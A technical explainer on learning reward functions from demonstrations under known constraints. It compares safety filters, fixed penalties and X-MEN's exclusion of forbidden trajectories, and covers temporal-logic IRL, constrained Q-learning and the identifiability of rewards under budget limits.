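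Later work has applied the loop of checking and correcting to neural networks. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), each counterexample adds nearby points to the training data, and training continues until the verifier finds no more counterexamples. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) states that, in general, the policy is safe if a verifier supplies the counterexamples and the loop ends. Zhou and Li's algorithm always ends because it can fall back on its safe starting policy.

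*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that tools for checking a single decision are much more mature than tools for checking what a policy does over many steps. It lists inaccurate models and rare failures over long periods among the open problems.

If a problem is small enough for a designer to compute the safe set, they can avoid some of this difficulty by checking single decisions. It is enough to check that the policy's action in every safe state keeps the system inside the set.

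## Excluding forbidden trajectories while the reward is learned

Zhou and Li's algorithm uses the rule to reject finished policies and then changes the reward. A designer can also build the rule into the model so that forbidden trajectories have zero probability, as X-MEN does during learning. This takes much more work than filtering a finished policy or adding a fixed penalty to the reward, so it is only worth doing if it has a benefit that those two methods lack.

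### A filter, a penalty and an exclusion

In the three-route example, the expert takes B on 80% of drives and C on the other 20%, and A is forbidden. The three ways of enforcing the rule give different results:

| Method | Fitted w | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Standard IRL, then a safety filter | −0.152 | 0% | 42% | 58% |
| Fixed penalty of 10 on A | 0.693 | 0.015% | 80% | 20% |
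| A excluded during learning and afterwards | 0.693 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

A safety filter discards forbidden trajectories before the policy picks one. It stops the car from taking A, but the reward was still learned with A included, and that reward favours long routes. The car therefore takes C on 58% of drives, almost three times as often as the expert.

The error comes from the fitted reward, not the filter. Filtering a model with w = 0.693 would give the same result as excluding A throughout, because both divide exp(reward) by its sum over B and C. So adding the filter afterwards does little harm if leaving the rule out during learning hardly changed the fitted reward, for example because the expert would almost never have wanted to break the rule.

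Many filters check one action at a time instead of whole trajectories, which can also skew the choice among permitted routes. Suppose a left turn leads to one permitted route and nine forbidden ones, a right turn leads to a single permitted route, and all eleven routes have equal reward. The unfiltered model turns left on 10 of every 11 drives. A filter that acts only at the next junction then sends all of those drives, 91% of the total, down the one permitted route on the left. Excluding whole trajectories gives each permitted route 50% of the drives. If all ten routes on the left were forbidden, the filter would leave the car with no permitted route on 91% of drives.

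*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) analyses how such errors build up when a safety layer corrects an imitator's actions. If the layer is active during training, the imitation error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If the layer is active only at run time, the error can grow with the square of the number of steps in the worst case, because the imitator has never learned to recover from the places where the layer takes it. Over 100 steps, for example, the error could be 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

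*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary reinforcement learning. If every action passes through the same filter during and after training, the policy eventually performs as well as one trained to satisfy the constraints. But the designer supplies the reward in that setting, so it can't be distorted by being inferred from demonstrations.

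A fixed penalty works better than a late filter in the three-route example. Subtracting 10 from A's reward before the fit gives the correct w, and the probability of taking A is then about 0.00015, or one drive in 6,900. That may well be low enough for a parking rule.

However, the penalty multiplies each forbidden trajectory's probability by exp(−10) ≈ 0.000045, so the violation rate also depends on how many forbidden trajectories there are. Ding and Xue's nine-by-nine grid has 265,729 paths between opposite corners. If only 265 of them were permitted, and all paths had equal reward before the penalty, about 4% of runs would still violate the constraints with a penalty of 10. Reducing that rate to one in a million would require a penalty of about 21, and the designer would need to know the ratio of forbidden to permitted paths to calculate it.

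Researchers still use penalties because they are easy to add to existing algorithms. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses automata to monitor compliance with temporal-logic rules, such as always avoiding collisions and eventually reaching the destination. It converts violations into costs and combines them with the task reward during training. This method can express rules about the order of events, but the costs discourage violations without ruling them out.

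*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) compares a penalty with a method that uses the constraints more directly. The method trains a neural network to copy a driver's actions on a simulated racing track. After each ordinary training step, it takes several safety steps, which pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. The finished network runs without a filter. Copying without constraints led to violations in 15% of episodes, and the new method reduced this to 1% without slowing the laps. The penalty, at its best setting, led to about six times as many violations as the new method.

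The method also has a convergence theorem, but Cao and Borrelli report that the theorem's conditions do not hold in the racing task. They attribute the improvement to the data collected during training. The method learns no reward, and a 1% violation rate would not satisfy a hard constraint. Still, the result suggests that how a designer builds in a rule matters even when the rule and the demonstrations stay the same.

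### How X-MEN works

X-MEN adds an indicator, the factor of 1 or 0 introduced earlier for hard constraints, to the maximum entropy formula:

P(trajectory) = indicator × exp(reward) × transition probabilities / Z

Scobee and Sastry had already used the indicator with a known reward to search for unknown constraints, and Ding and Xue used it with known constraints to learn the reward. The indicator also follows from the maximum entropy principle. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) derives it by maximizing entropy over the permitted trajectories only, with separate reward weights for each group of experts.

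The gradient keeps its old form, but the model's average now covers permitted trajectories only:

gradient = demonstrated features − expected features over permitted trajectories

In the three-route example, excluding A changes the direction of the first step. At w = 0, all available routes are equally likely. If A is included, the model's mean length is 4 kilometres, so the expert's mean of 4.4 suggests a preference for long routes. Excluding A raises the model's mean to 5, so the expert seems to prefer short routes.

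Each iteration of X-MEN goes like this:

1. Draw some demonstrations at random and average their features.
2. Draw two batches of permitted trajectories from the current model, ignoring the transition probabilities.
3. Correct for the transition probabilities by weighting each trajectory by its own. The weighted features come from one batch and the total weight from the other.
4. Move the reward weights in proportion to the difference between the two averages.

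After K iterations, the algorithm returns the average of the weights from all iterations. The paper mixes two sign conventions. Its model uses exp(reward), but its sampling formula uses the exponential of minus the weighted features, which makes the weights costs. The update in step 4 goes in the right direction only if the weights are costs.

Drawing the trajectories in step 2 is the hard part. One could draw from the unconstrained model and discard the forbidden trajectories, but if only one in a million is permitted, each usable sample takes about a million draws. An optimization program can search for a permitted trajectory directly, and Ding and Xue used a commercial one, IBM's CPLEX. But the program returns whichever solution it finds, and may return the same one every time. The average over its answers would then not be a valid estimate of the average under the model.

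X-MEN gets around this with random parity checks, called XOR constraints. It writes each trajectory as a string of binary digits, one for every combination of state and action. A digit is 1 if the trajectory uses that combination and 0 otherwise. The nine-by-nine grid with three actions needs 243 digits. *Solving Satisfiability Modulo Counting for Symbolic and Statistical AI Integration* (2023), which uses XOR constraints for other problems, describes how to generate a check. Each digit is included with probability one half, and a separate coin flip decides whether the number of ones among the included digits must be even or odd.

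Suppose four permitted trajectories have the codes 1100, 1010, 0110 and 0101. The first check requires an even number of ones among the first and third digits. Codes 1010 and 0101 pass, with two and zero ones, while the other two fail. The second check requires an odd number of ones in the first digit alone, which leaves 1010. The program now has only one solution to find, selected by chance.

Each trajectory passes a random check with probability one half, so ten checks reduce 1,000 trajectories to about one. The number that pass every check varies, so the sampling is approximate. The method guarantees that the sample average of any non-negative quantity is, in expectation, within a chosen factor δ of its true value. A discretization step extends the method to trajectories with unequal rewards.

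The sampling takes a lot of computation. In each iteration, the first sample takes on the order of n × ln(n/γ) calls to the optimization program, where n is the number of digits and γ is the permitted chance of failure. For 243 digits and γ = 0.1, that is roughly 1,900 calls, up to a constant factor. Later samples in the same iteration take one call each, because the algorithm has already determined how many checks to add. Each call can take exponential time in the worst case.

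Every trajectory that X-MEN generates obeys the constraints, even when the learned reward fits poorly, because the optimization program never returns a forbidden one. Ding and Xue also say that a designer can add constraints to the trained model without retraining it.

This guarantee covers the trajectories that X-MEN generates, and a real system is certain to follow those only if transitions are deterministic. On the icy road to the station, X-MEN would generate only drives in which the car never slides. A real car following them would still slide into the pedestrian street about 21% of the time, because nobody can control how the ice behaves. When transitions are random, a designer can instead delete every action that might lead out of the safe set and run maximum causal entropy IRL with the remaining actions.

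### The convergence theorem

Ding and Xue state that X-MEN converges to the best reward function at a "linear rate". If L is the training loss, which is lower when the demonstrations are more probable under the model, the theorem reads:

E[L after K iterations] − lowest possible L ≤ δ²D²/(2ηK) + ησ₁²/(δ²M₁) + ησ₂²/(δ²M₂)

where:

- D is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones.
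- η is the step size.
- M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of demonstrations and of generated trajectories per batch in each iteration.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are upper limits on how much the features vary in the demonstrations and in the model.

The first term shrinks as 1/K, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many iterations. In optimization, a linear rate usually means that each iteration multiplies the error by a constant below 1, which is much faster. If that constant were one half, four more iterations would be enough for a tenfold reduction. The other two terms do not shrink as K grows. A smaller step size reduces them but increases the first term, and larger batches reduce them but require more sampling.

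The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations in the dataset. M₁ counts only how many the algorithm draws from the dataset in each iteration, and it may draw the same ones repeatedly. The lowest possible loss is also relative to the available demonstrations, however few there are.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the gradient estimate is accurate to within a constant factor, but XOR sampling ensures this only for the model's average features. The gradient is the difference between two averages, and it is zero at the best weights. Even a small relative error in one of the averages makes the estimated gradient nonzero there, so training moves away from the best weights.

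For example, suppose the sampler draws route C 10% too often. Training stops when C makes up 20% of the samples, but its probability under the fitted reward is only 18%, with w at 0.75 instead of 0.69. More iterations would not remove this error, but a more accurate sampler would reduce it. The constraint guarantee does not depend on this part of the proof.

### What the experiments compare

On the nine-by-nine grid, 70% of the demonstrations took an upper path and 30% a lower one, so Ding and Xue could test whether each method learned both the preference and the rules. They generated 100 trajectories with each method. All of X-MEN's were valid, but no more than half of the competitors' were. Neither longer training nor more demonstrations helped the competitors much.

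X-MEN also came closest to the 70/30 split. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.005, which here means the split was off by four or five percentage points. With 100 trajectories, chance alone often produces an error of that size, so X-MEN matched the preference about as closely as this test could measure.

The competing methods had much less information. Maximum entropy IRL and a related method, relative entropy IRL, received none of the constraints. Scobee and Sastry's method infers forbidden states from the demonstrations, but it cannot represent a cell that every trajectory must visit. The gap between 100% and 50% therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that a method given the constraints follows them better than methods that were not.

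The comparison omits two fairer competitors. The first is standard IRL with a filter that discards invalid trajectories. If half of a method's trajectories are valid, filtering gives 100% valid trajectories for about two draws each, and the methods would then have to be compared on whether their valid trajectories have the right 70/30 split. Ding and Xue charted each method's valid trajectories by path, which nearly tests this, and X-MEN's lead there is better evidence for excluding trajectories during learning than the 100% figure is. The second is maximum entropy IRL on the product of the grid and a memory.

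The second experiment used the recorded paths of the ten volunteers, who walked around obstacles on a floor divided into cells one foot square. Each method trained for four hours, and only X-MEN's trajectories obeyed every rule. In its ten plotted trajectories, X-MEN moves up before going through a gap between two obstacles, because any other approach would later force it to break the rule against repeating an action more than three times in a row.

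The plotted trajectories are not evidence that X-MEN learned the volunteers' preference for short paths, although the paper also presents them that way. The only actions are moving up and moving right, so every path from the start to the goal has the same number of steps, whatever reward the algorithm learned.

### An exact alternative for small memories

Ding and Xue use sampling because they expect dynamic programming to fail on such constraints. But as explained earlier, dynamic programming works once the state includes a memory of the visited symbols, and the grid then has at most 405 states.

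The exact calculation on these states is short:

1. Give every final state the value 1 if the trajectory has kept all the rules and 0 if it has not.
2. Work backwards. For each earlier state, multiply exp(reward) for each permitted action by the value of the state it leads to, and add up the results.
3. The value of the starting state is the partition function Z.
4. To generate a trajectory, work forwards and choose each action with a probability equal to its share of the sum in step 2.

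A state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the rules has the value 0, so step 4 never leads there. With 405 states and three actions, one backward pass adds up at most 1,215 terms. The result is exact, so the factor δ and the gap in the proof don't matter. This method can also handle the volunteers' task, because the rule about repeated actions needs only seven memory states when there are two actions. So in both of the paper's experiments, X-MEN uses difficult sampling for a problem that a few lines of ordinary code could have solved exactly.

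Sampling becomes necessary when the memory is too large to list. A delivery robot that has to visit 30 addresses in any order needs 2³⁰ memory states, or about a billion, for every position on the map. A robot that moves in four directions and may never enter the same cell twice has to remember every cell it has visited, which on a nine-by-nine grid means up to 2⁸¹ combinations. An optimization program can encode this last rule with one inequality per cell, although finding a solution might still take very long. The backward pass could not begin, because there are too many combinations to list.

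X-MEN's encoding limits which of these problems it can handle. It has one digit for each state-action pair, which records whether a trajectory used that pair, but not when or how often. This is enough on grids where the agent can never turn back. If the agent can return to the same place, the designer has to add time or memory to the state, which increases the number of digits.

### Putting temporal logic into the learner

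Five years before X-MEN, Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, combined IRL with the product of task and memory. An agent on a ten-by-ten grid had to visit two green cells in either order and then a yellow cell, without entering a red one. The automaton for this rule has six memory states: four for progress with the green cells, one for success and one for failure. Combined with the 100 grid cells, these give a product with 600 states.

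The study used a form of IRL in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, and compared three learners. All the demonstrations began in the same cell, and none covered the upper right of the grid.

The first learner, which did not know the rule, gave a large weight to a feature that marked the demonstrated actions. It copied these actions where it could but did not learn that visiting green cells and avoiding red ones mattered. The second learner worked on the product. Its probability of success rose considerably, but its weight for avoiding red cells stayed small, and it did worst in the upper right.

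The third learner's training objective favored making the demonstrations probable and added a bonus for a high probability of satisfying the rule, summed over all possible starting cells. The rule therefore influenced training even in parts of the grid without demonstrations. The learner satisfied the rule with a probability of 99.9% on average over the starting cells and 96.2% from the worst one. The bonus only slightly affected how well the model fitted the demonstrations, so in this task the preference and the rule did not conflict.

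The second learner's results confirm that memory alone is not enough. The third learner does much better, but it still has a failure rate of up to 3.8% because its bonus is finite and its policy gives every action some probability. If moves on the grid are deterministic, the designer could eliminate these failures by deleting every action that leads to the failure state.

Wen and colleagues also left the red cells out of the rule on purpose, so the learner had to infer from the demonstrations that it should avoid them. It mostly did, although it performed much worse from some cells next to an obstacle. They warn that missing memory is a more serious problem than a missing prohibition, because no reward can make up for missing memory. A designer who cannot write the automaton would have to learn it as well as the reward. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab,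 Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows which trajectories contain enough information to recover the automaton.

*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to learners that see only part of their surroundings. Its algorithm looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's features and satisfy a temporal-logic rule with at least a chosen probability. A probability bound is the strongest guarantee possible in the paper's first example, a maze where the agent slips on 10% of its moves.

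The agent in the maze sees only the walls next to it and must stay out of two trap cells with probability at least 0.9. The reward features already included a marker for the traps. When the expert could see the whole maze, a learner with neither memory nor the trap-avoidance rule earned 57% less reward than when the expert's view was limited too. A learner with memory but not the rule earned 18% less. Learners that knew the rule lost almost nothing. An expert who sees more takes routes that the learner can't safely copy, and the learner seems to use the rule to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour it has to preserve.

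In a harder task, the agent had to have at least a 0.98 probability of reaching an exit without two moving players detecting it. The algorithm failed to learn this without the rule but learned an optimal policy with it.

Djeumou and colleagues also ran the same algorithm with and without the rule, using different numbers of demonstrations. Knowing the rule helped more when there were fewer demonstrations. This is most of the experiment needed to test the value of a known rule, but they measured total reward rather than violations and did not vary how tempting it was to break the rule.

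The paper's largest demonstration used a simulated ground vehicle in a village, with 3,350 states and ten recorded drives. The rule was to stay off gravel until reaching the goal, with probability at least 0.9. Only the learner given the rule avoided the gravel, and the paper reports a 294% gain in total reward. Two details affect how much can be concluded from this about IRL with known rules. The true reward included a penalty of 30 for gravel, so the score partly measured obedience to the rule. The expert had also often driven on gravel, so the demonstrations conflicted with the rule.

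The algorithm can handle such a conflict because it treats the bound as adjustable. At each step, it solves a simplified problem in which the policy may miss the bound with a penalty, then computes the policy's actual probability of satisfying the rule and penalizes any shortfall. This keeps the calculation feasible, but the final policy may still miss the bound, so a designer should check its probability of satisfying the rule before relying on it.

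### When the expert did not have to obey the rule

In the three-route example, the expert obeys the same rule the car will have to obey. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) considers demonstrations from someone who was free to break that rule. The method uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

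The method assumes that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's Q-value. If the expert turns left four times as often as right, the two Q-values differ by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value leaves the immediate reward. This requires solving one small set of linear equations per state, whereas maximum entropy IRL must re-solve the whole decision problem every time the reward changes. On a 32-by-32 test grid, the basic version took under two minutes and maximum entropy IRL took eight hours.

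To add the constraints, Kalweit and colleagues train a second set of Q-values on the same reward. They calculate these values on the assumption that the agent will take only permitted actions from the next state onwards. The final policy picks the permitted action with the highest value.

The second set makes the policy plan ahead. Suppose a left turn leads either to the five-minute pedestrian street or to a detour that makes the journey 12 minutes, while a right turn leads to the eight-minute main road. Ordinary Q-values favour the left turn because they are computed as if the car could use the pedestrian street. A filter at the entrance to that street would then force the car to take the detour. The constrained Q-values are based on a 12-minute journey for the left turn, so the car turns right.

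This requires a list of permitted actions, which isn't available when the constraints are unknown. In that case, Papadopoulos and Vouros train the Q-values of demonstrated actions to be higher than those of other actions on average. That makes unfamiliar behaviour less likely but does not exclude it.

Kalweit and colleagues tested their method on lane changes on a simulated three-lane motorway. The demonstrator was a trained driving program that did not have to keep right, as on an American highway. The learner had to follow a version of the German rule, which requires a car to move right when there is a gap of at least 20 seconds. They trained the learner five times on 50,000 recorded decisions and tested it in 260 traffic situations with 30 to 90 vehicles.

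The learner committed no violations, because its policy cannot choose a forbidden lane change, and it drove only slightly slower than the demonstrator. It also did well with 1,000 recorded decisions, or about half an hour of driving. The small loss of speed is more interesting than the absence of violations, because it shows that a reward learned from drivers under one rule was still useful under another. Separate controllers handled acceleration and collision avoidance, so the test did not cover learning those.

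Learning the reward without the rule is the right choice when the rule did not bind the expert. If the expert in the three-route example were free to use A and had w = 0.693, they would take A on 76% of drives, B on 19% and C on 5%. Standard IRL would recover w correctly from these demonstrations, and filtering out A when the policy runs would then give 80% for B and 20% for C. Excluding A during learning would fail, because the demonstrations average 2.6 kilometres and the shortest permitted route is 4 kilometres. A designer should therefore apply a rule during learning if it bound the expert, and when the policy runs if it binds the policy.

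The method of Kalweit and colleagues could also work with an expert who obeyed the rule, provided that every action has its own reward. The difference in reward between B and C is then ln 4 whether or not A is available. The reward for A would depend on the logarithm of zero, which the algorithm replaces with an arbitrary low number, but this does no harm as long as A stays excluded. A neural network is less safe because it estimates the rewards of similar actions together, so the very low value for A could lower the estimates for permitted routes that resemble it.

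## Learning a reward under a limit on expected cost

A budget constraint limits an average, such as at most two minutes per drive in bus lanes. No single drive can break it, so it can't be enforced by excluding trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour developed a theory of IRL with known budget constraints in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Much of the theory concerns whether a reward learned under one limit still works when the limit or the environment changes.

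### Occupancy measures and the min-max problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision process with one or more costs added. The policy has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping each expected total cost within its limit. This is awkward to solve in terms of action probabilities, because the problem is then not convex in general. The usual remedy is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action:

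μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s, a at step 0) + γ × P(s, a at step 1) + γ² × P(s, a at step 2) + …]

Here γ is the discount factor, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add to one. If a task has only one state, the occupancies are the action probabilities.

The average reward per step is each state-action pair's reward times μ(s, a), the share of steps spent on that pair, added up over all pairs. The average cost is calculated the same way, so a budget constraint is a single linear inequality in μ. If two policies stay within the limit, so does any policy whose shares are a weighted average of theirs, which makes the problem convex. Dividing each μ(s, a) in the solution by the total share for state s gives the policy's action probabilities.

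IRL then looks for the reward r that solves

min over r of max over μ within the limits of [r·μ + bonus(μ) − r·μ_E]

where μ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, r·μ is the average reward, and the bonus rewards randomness, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. For each candidate reward, the inner part finds the permitted policy that beats the expert by the most. The outer part picks the reward that makes this margin smallest. If the expert is optimal for at least one candidate reward, the solutions are exactly the candidates for which that is true. Standard IRL solves the same problem, except that the inner part also searches policies that exceed the limits.

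Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour solve it by repeating three small updates:

1. Improve the policy for the current reward minus a penalty on the cost.
2. Raise the penalty if the policy exceeds the limit, and otherwise lower it, but never below zero.
3. Increase the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the policy, and decrease it for whatever the expert does less often.

### The case for ignoring the limit

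Step 2 suggests a shortcut. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with the randomness bonus, the constrained problem has the same single solution as an unconstrained problem with the reward

r − ξ × cost

for some number ξ ≥ 0. This number acts as a price on the cost, set just high enough to keep the policy within the limit. A designer could therefore run standard IRL without mentioning the limit and let it learn the reward with the price already subtracted.

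Their two-action example illustrates this. An expert chooses between actions a and b, and b is worth 2 more than a. With the bonus, an unconstrained expert would choose b e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 88% of the time, but the limit allows only 75%, so the expert chooses b exactly 75% of the time. Because b is chosen three times as often as a, standard IRL infers a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The missing 0.90 is ξ, and the learned policy also chooses b 75% of the time. A 90% limit would not have affected the expert, and standard IRL would have found the true difference of 2.

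The shortcut depends on the bonus. Suppose instead that b is worth 1 more than a, the limit is again 75%, and there is no bonus. The expert still chooses b as often as permitted. The corresponding penalty for choosing b is now 1, which makes the two actions equally good, so every policy is optimal, including one that always chooses b and breaks the limit. Apprenticeship learning has no bonus, so the theorem does not justify ignoring a limit there.

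The theorem also requires that some policy stay within the limit while giving every action a positive probability, which is impossible when the limit is zero. In the two-action example, a limit of 1% on b requires a penalty of about 6.6, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 11.2. The penalty grows without bound as the limit approaches zero, so the equivalence holds for positive limits but not for hard constraints.

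### When the reward cannot express the price

Even when the constraint is a budget, standard IRL can learn r − ξ × cost only if that reward is among its candidates. Suppose the driver to the station now has three routes. The quickest takes 6 minutes, 4 of them in a bus lane, while the main road takes 8 minutes and the ring road 10. The driver may spend an average of at most 2 minutes per drive in bus lanes, so they can take the bus-lane route on at most half of mornings. As before, the driver is three times as likely to choose a route as one that takes 2 minutes longer. Without the limit, they would take the bus-lane route on 69% of mornings. With the limit, they take that route on 50%, the main road on 37.5% and the ring road on 12.5%.

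The designer can fit the reward with or without the limit, using either travel time alone or travel time plus a marker for the bus lane:

| How the reward is fitted | Bus-lane route | Main road | Ring road | Bus-lane route once the limit is lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own behaviour | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 69% |
| Without the limit, time only | 54% | 30% | 16% | 54% |
| Without the limit, time and marker | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
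| With the limit, time only | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 69% |
| With the limit, time and marker | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | Anything from 50% to 100% |

With time as the only feature, standard IRL cannot represent the penalty for using the bus-lane route separately. It can only account for the driver using the quickest route less than expected by reducing the weight on time, so it fits −0.30 per minute instead of −0.55. The resulting policy still exceeds the limit and takes the ring road too often. Adding the marker as a feature corrects the behaviour. Its weight is −0.81, a penalty for using the bus-lane route equivalent to about a minute and a half of driving.

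### When conditions change

The penalty of 0.81 is right only for the limit and the roads at the time of the recordings. If the council lifts the limit, the policy still applies the penalty and takes the bus-lane route on 50% of mornings, although the driver would now take it on 69%. In the two-action example, the learner stays at 75% while the expert moves to 88%.

If the roads change, the policy may take the bus-lane route too often or too rarely. If roadworks lengthen the main road to 12 minutes, the bus-lane route becomes more attractive and the old penalty is too low. The policy then takes that route on 75% of mornings, which averages three minutes in bus lanes per drive and breaks the limit. If the bus-lane route slows to 8 minutes instead, the driver would take it on 43% of mornings without any penalty. The policy still applies the old penalty, so it takes the route on only 25% of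 mornings.

Even if standard IRL learned the reward without the limit, a designer can prevent the violations by imposing the limit when the policy runs. After the roadworks on the main road, imposing the limit adds the missing part of the price, and the policy matches the driver exactly. With a single limit, this works whenever the new conditions require a price at least as high as the old one. If they require a lower price, imposing the limit does not help, because the policy is already within it and is too cautious. Leaving out the limit during learning is therefore much less dangerous than leaving it out when the policy runs, provided that the reward can express the price.

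### What a known limit hides

The last row of the table shows that including the limit does not always recover the reward. An expert who is already at the limit would behave the same way if they liked the restricted option even more. In the two-action example, the expert chooses b 75% of the time whether b is worth 1.10 more than a, or 2, or 20. IRL with the limit can therefore show only that the difference is at least 1.10. Standard IRL gives a single answer of 1.10, which is the lowest value in this range and not the true one.

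Even without constraints, a reward is also ambiguous because of potential shaping. This assigns a number, called a potential, to every state and adds to each step's reward the potential of the current state minus the discounted expected potential of the next one. These additions cancel along a trajectory, except for the potential at the start, so they do not change which policy is best. Without constraints, maximum causal entropy IRL recovers the reward up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when a constraint is active, meaning that the expert meets it exactly, the recovered reward may also include any non-negative multiple of the cost.

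Potential shaping is harmless until the dynamics change. The expected potential of the next state depends on the transition probabilities, so additions to the reward that cancel on dry roads may not cancel on ice. The paper's main transfer theorem, which assumes an entropy-like bonus, says that the rewards that fit the expert all give the right behaviour under all nearby dynamics and all limits only if they differ from the true reward by no more than a constant. IRL can never meet this condition if the designer allows any reward function and there is more than one state.

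The designer therefore has to restrict the candidate rewards. The paper gives a sufficient condition in terms of matrix rank, which counts how many columns of a matrix are independent of one another:

rank[Φ, E − γP, Ψ] = rank[Φ] + rank[E − γP, Ψ]

The columns of Φ are the reward features, those of E − γP generate all potential shaping, and those of Ψ are the costs. The condition is that no nonzero reward built from the features can equal a combination of potential shaping and costs. If it holds and the true reward is among the candidates, IRL with the constraints recovers that reward exactly.

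In the bus-lane example, travel time passes this test. The constraint does not distort the choice between the main road and the ring road, so that choice reveals the value of a minute, which determines the value of the bus-lane route. The marker fails because it is a multiple of the cost. It lets standard IRL imitate the driver, but it prevents IRL with the limit from identifying the reward. In the two-action example, no choice of features would pass, because b's only alternative is a, which leaves no comparison that the constraint does not distort.

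A designer can run this test before collecting any demonstrations, because it needs only the features, the dynamics and the costs. But it can't show whether the true reward is among the candidates. If time is the only feature and the driver also dislikes traffic lights, the test passes but the learned reward will be wrong.

### The 36-state experiment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested these predictions on the 36-cell grid described earlier, with its two restricted areas. Each move has a 90% chance of going as intended and otherwise ends in a random neighbouring cell. The true reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. The learners received the expert's exact occupancies and used features for either the 20 cells on the edge or all 36. The edge features pass the rank test, but the full set fails because the features of the cells in a restricted area add up to that area's cost.

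The researchers then computed the best policy for each learned reward, first with the original limits and then without any. The table compares these policies with what the expert would do in the same conditions. The difference in occupancies is summed over all states and actions, and the shortfall includes the randomness bonus.

| Learning method | Difference, original limits | Shortfall, original limits | Difference, limits lifted | Shortfall, limits lifted |
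|---|---|---|---|---|
| With constraints, edge features | 0.00000001 | below 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000001 | below 10⁻¹² |
| With constraints, all cells | 0.000002 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Without constraints, edge features | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Without constraints, all cells | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The results follow the same pattern as those in the bus-lane table. When learning without constraints, using features for all cells instead of only the edge cut the shortfall under the original limits to a tenth, but doubled it once the limits were lifted. The extra features let the learner represent the price, which was wrong once the limits were gone. A designer who compared the two rewards under the original limits would have picked the one that transfers worse.

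With constraints and features for all cells, the reward transferred well even though it failed the rank test. In theory, the error could have been much larger, so the good transfer depended on which of the many rewards that fit the algorithm happened to find. The nearly perfect result for the edge features also depended on a favourable choice, because those 20 features could represent the true reward, and a designer with a real task would not know whether theirs could.

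Another experiment replaced the exact occupancies with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 recorded trajectories of 10,000 steps each, and repeated each case ten times. With constraints, the learned policy approached the expert's as the number of trajectories grew, but without them its error stayed large at every number of trajectories.

The set-up put standard IRL at a disadvantage, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that more data cannot make up for a missing constraint. The learners had a feature for every cell, but the weights were capped. In one version their absolute values could add up to at most 1, and in the other the square root of the sum of their squares could be at most 1/√2. The true reward has two values of 0.5 and reaches both caps exactly, leaving little or no room for a penalty on the restricted areas. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise suspect that no reward within the caps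 could make the expert optimal when the learner ignored the constraints. With looser caps, standard IRL would probably have imitated the expert better, as it did in the experiment with exact occupancies.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study IRL with the randomness bonus and without constraints. They prove that the learner's error relative to the best available candidate shrinks roughly as 1/n with n demonstrations, even if no candidate reward fits the expert. Their 2023 bound shrank only as 1/√n. Ten times as many demonstrations thus remove about 90% of the sampling error but none of the error caused by a poor set of candidates. In the bus-lane example with time as the only feature, standard IRL would still converge to 54%, though faster than previously proved.

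### Transfer to new dynamics

Recording experts who have the same reward but face different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. Earlier work showed that two experts can be enough if their dynamics satisfy a rank condition and the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the rank condition is not enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

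Their counterexample has a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. In one environment, the agent's actions don't affect its next state. In another, they affect it very slightly, and only in the bad state. Experts in both environments act almost at random because they can hardly influence anything. A reward with the opposite sign, which favors the bad state, fits both experts almost perfectly, even though the rank condition holds. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, it leaves that state about 34% of the time with the true reward and about 64% of the time with the reversed one.

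The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank condition with principal angles, which measure how much two environments differ in which parts of the reward they hide. If the relevant angle is small, halving it makes the guaranteed error about four times as large. In a test on a grid where the experts faced wind from different directions, the learned reward transferred better to new conditions when the wind was stronger. The guarantee is very loose. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor in the error bound for entropy bonuses is 4¹², or about 17 million.

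Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses which environments to record demonstrations in. They split its error in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part that does not. The second part comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but are not revealed by any of the recorded ones.

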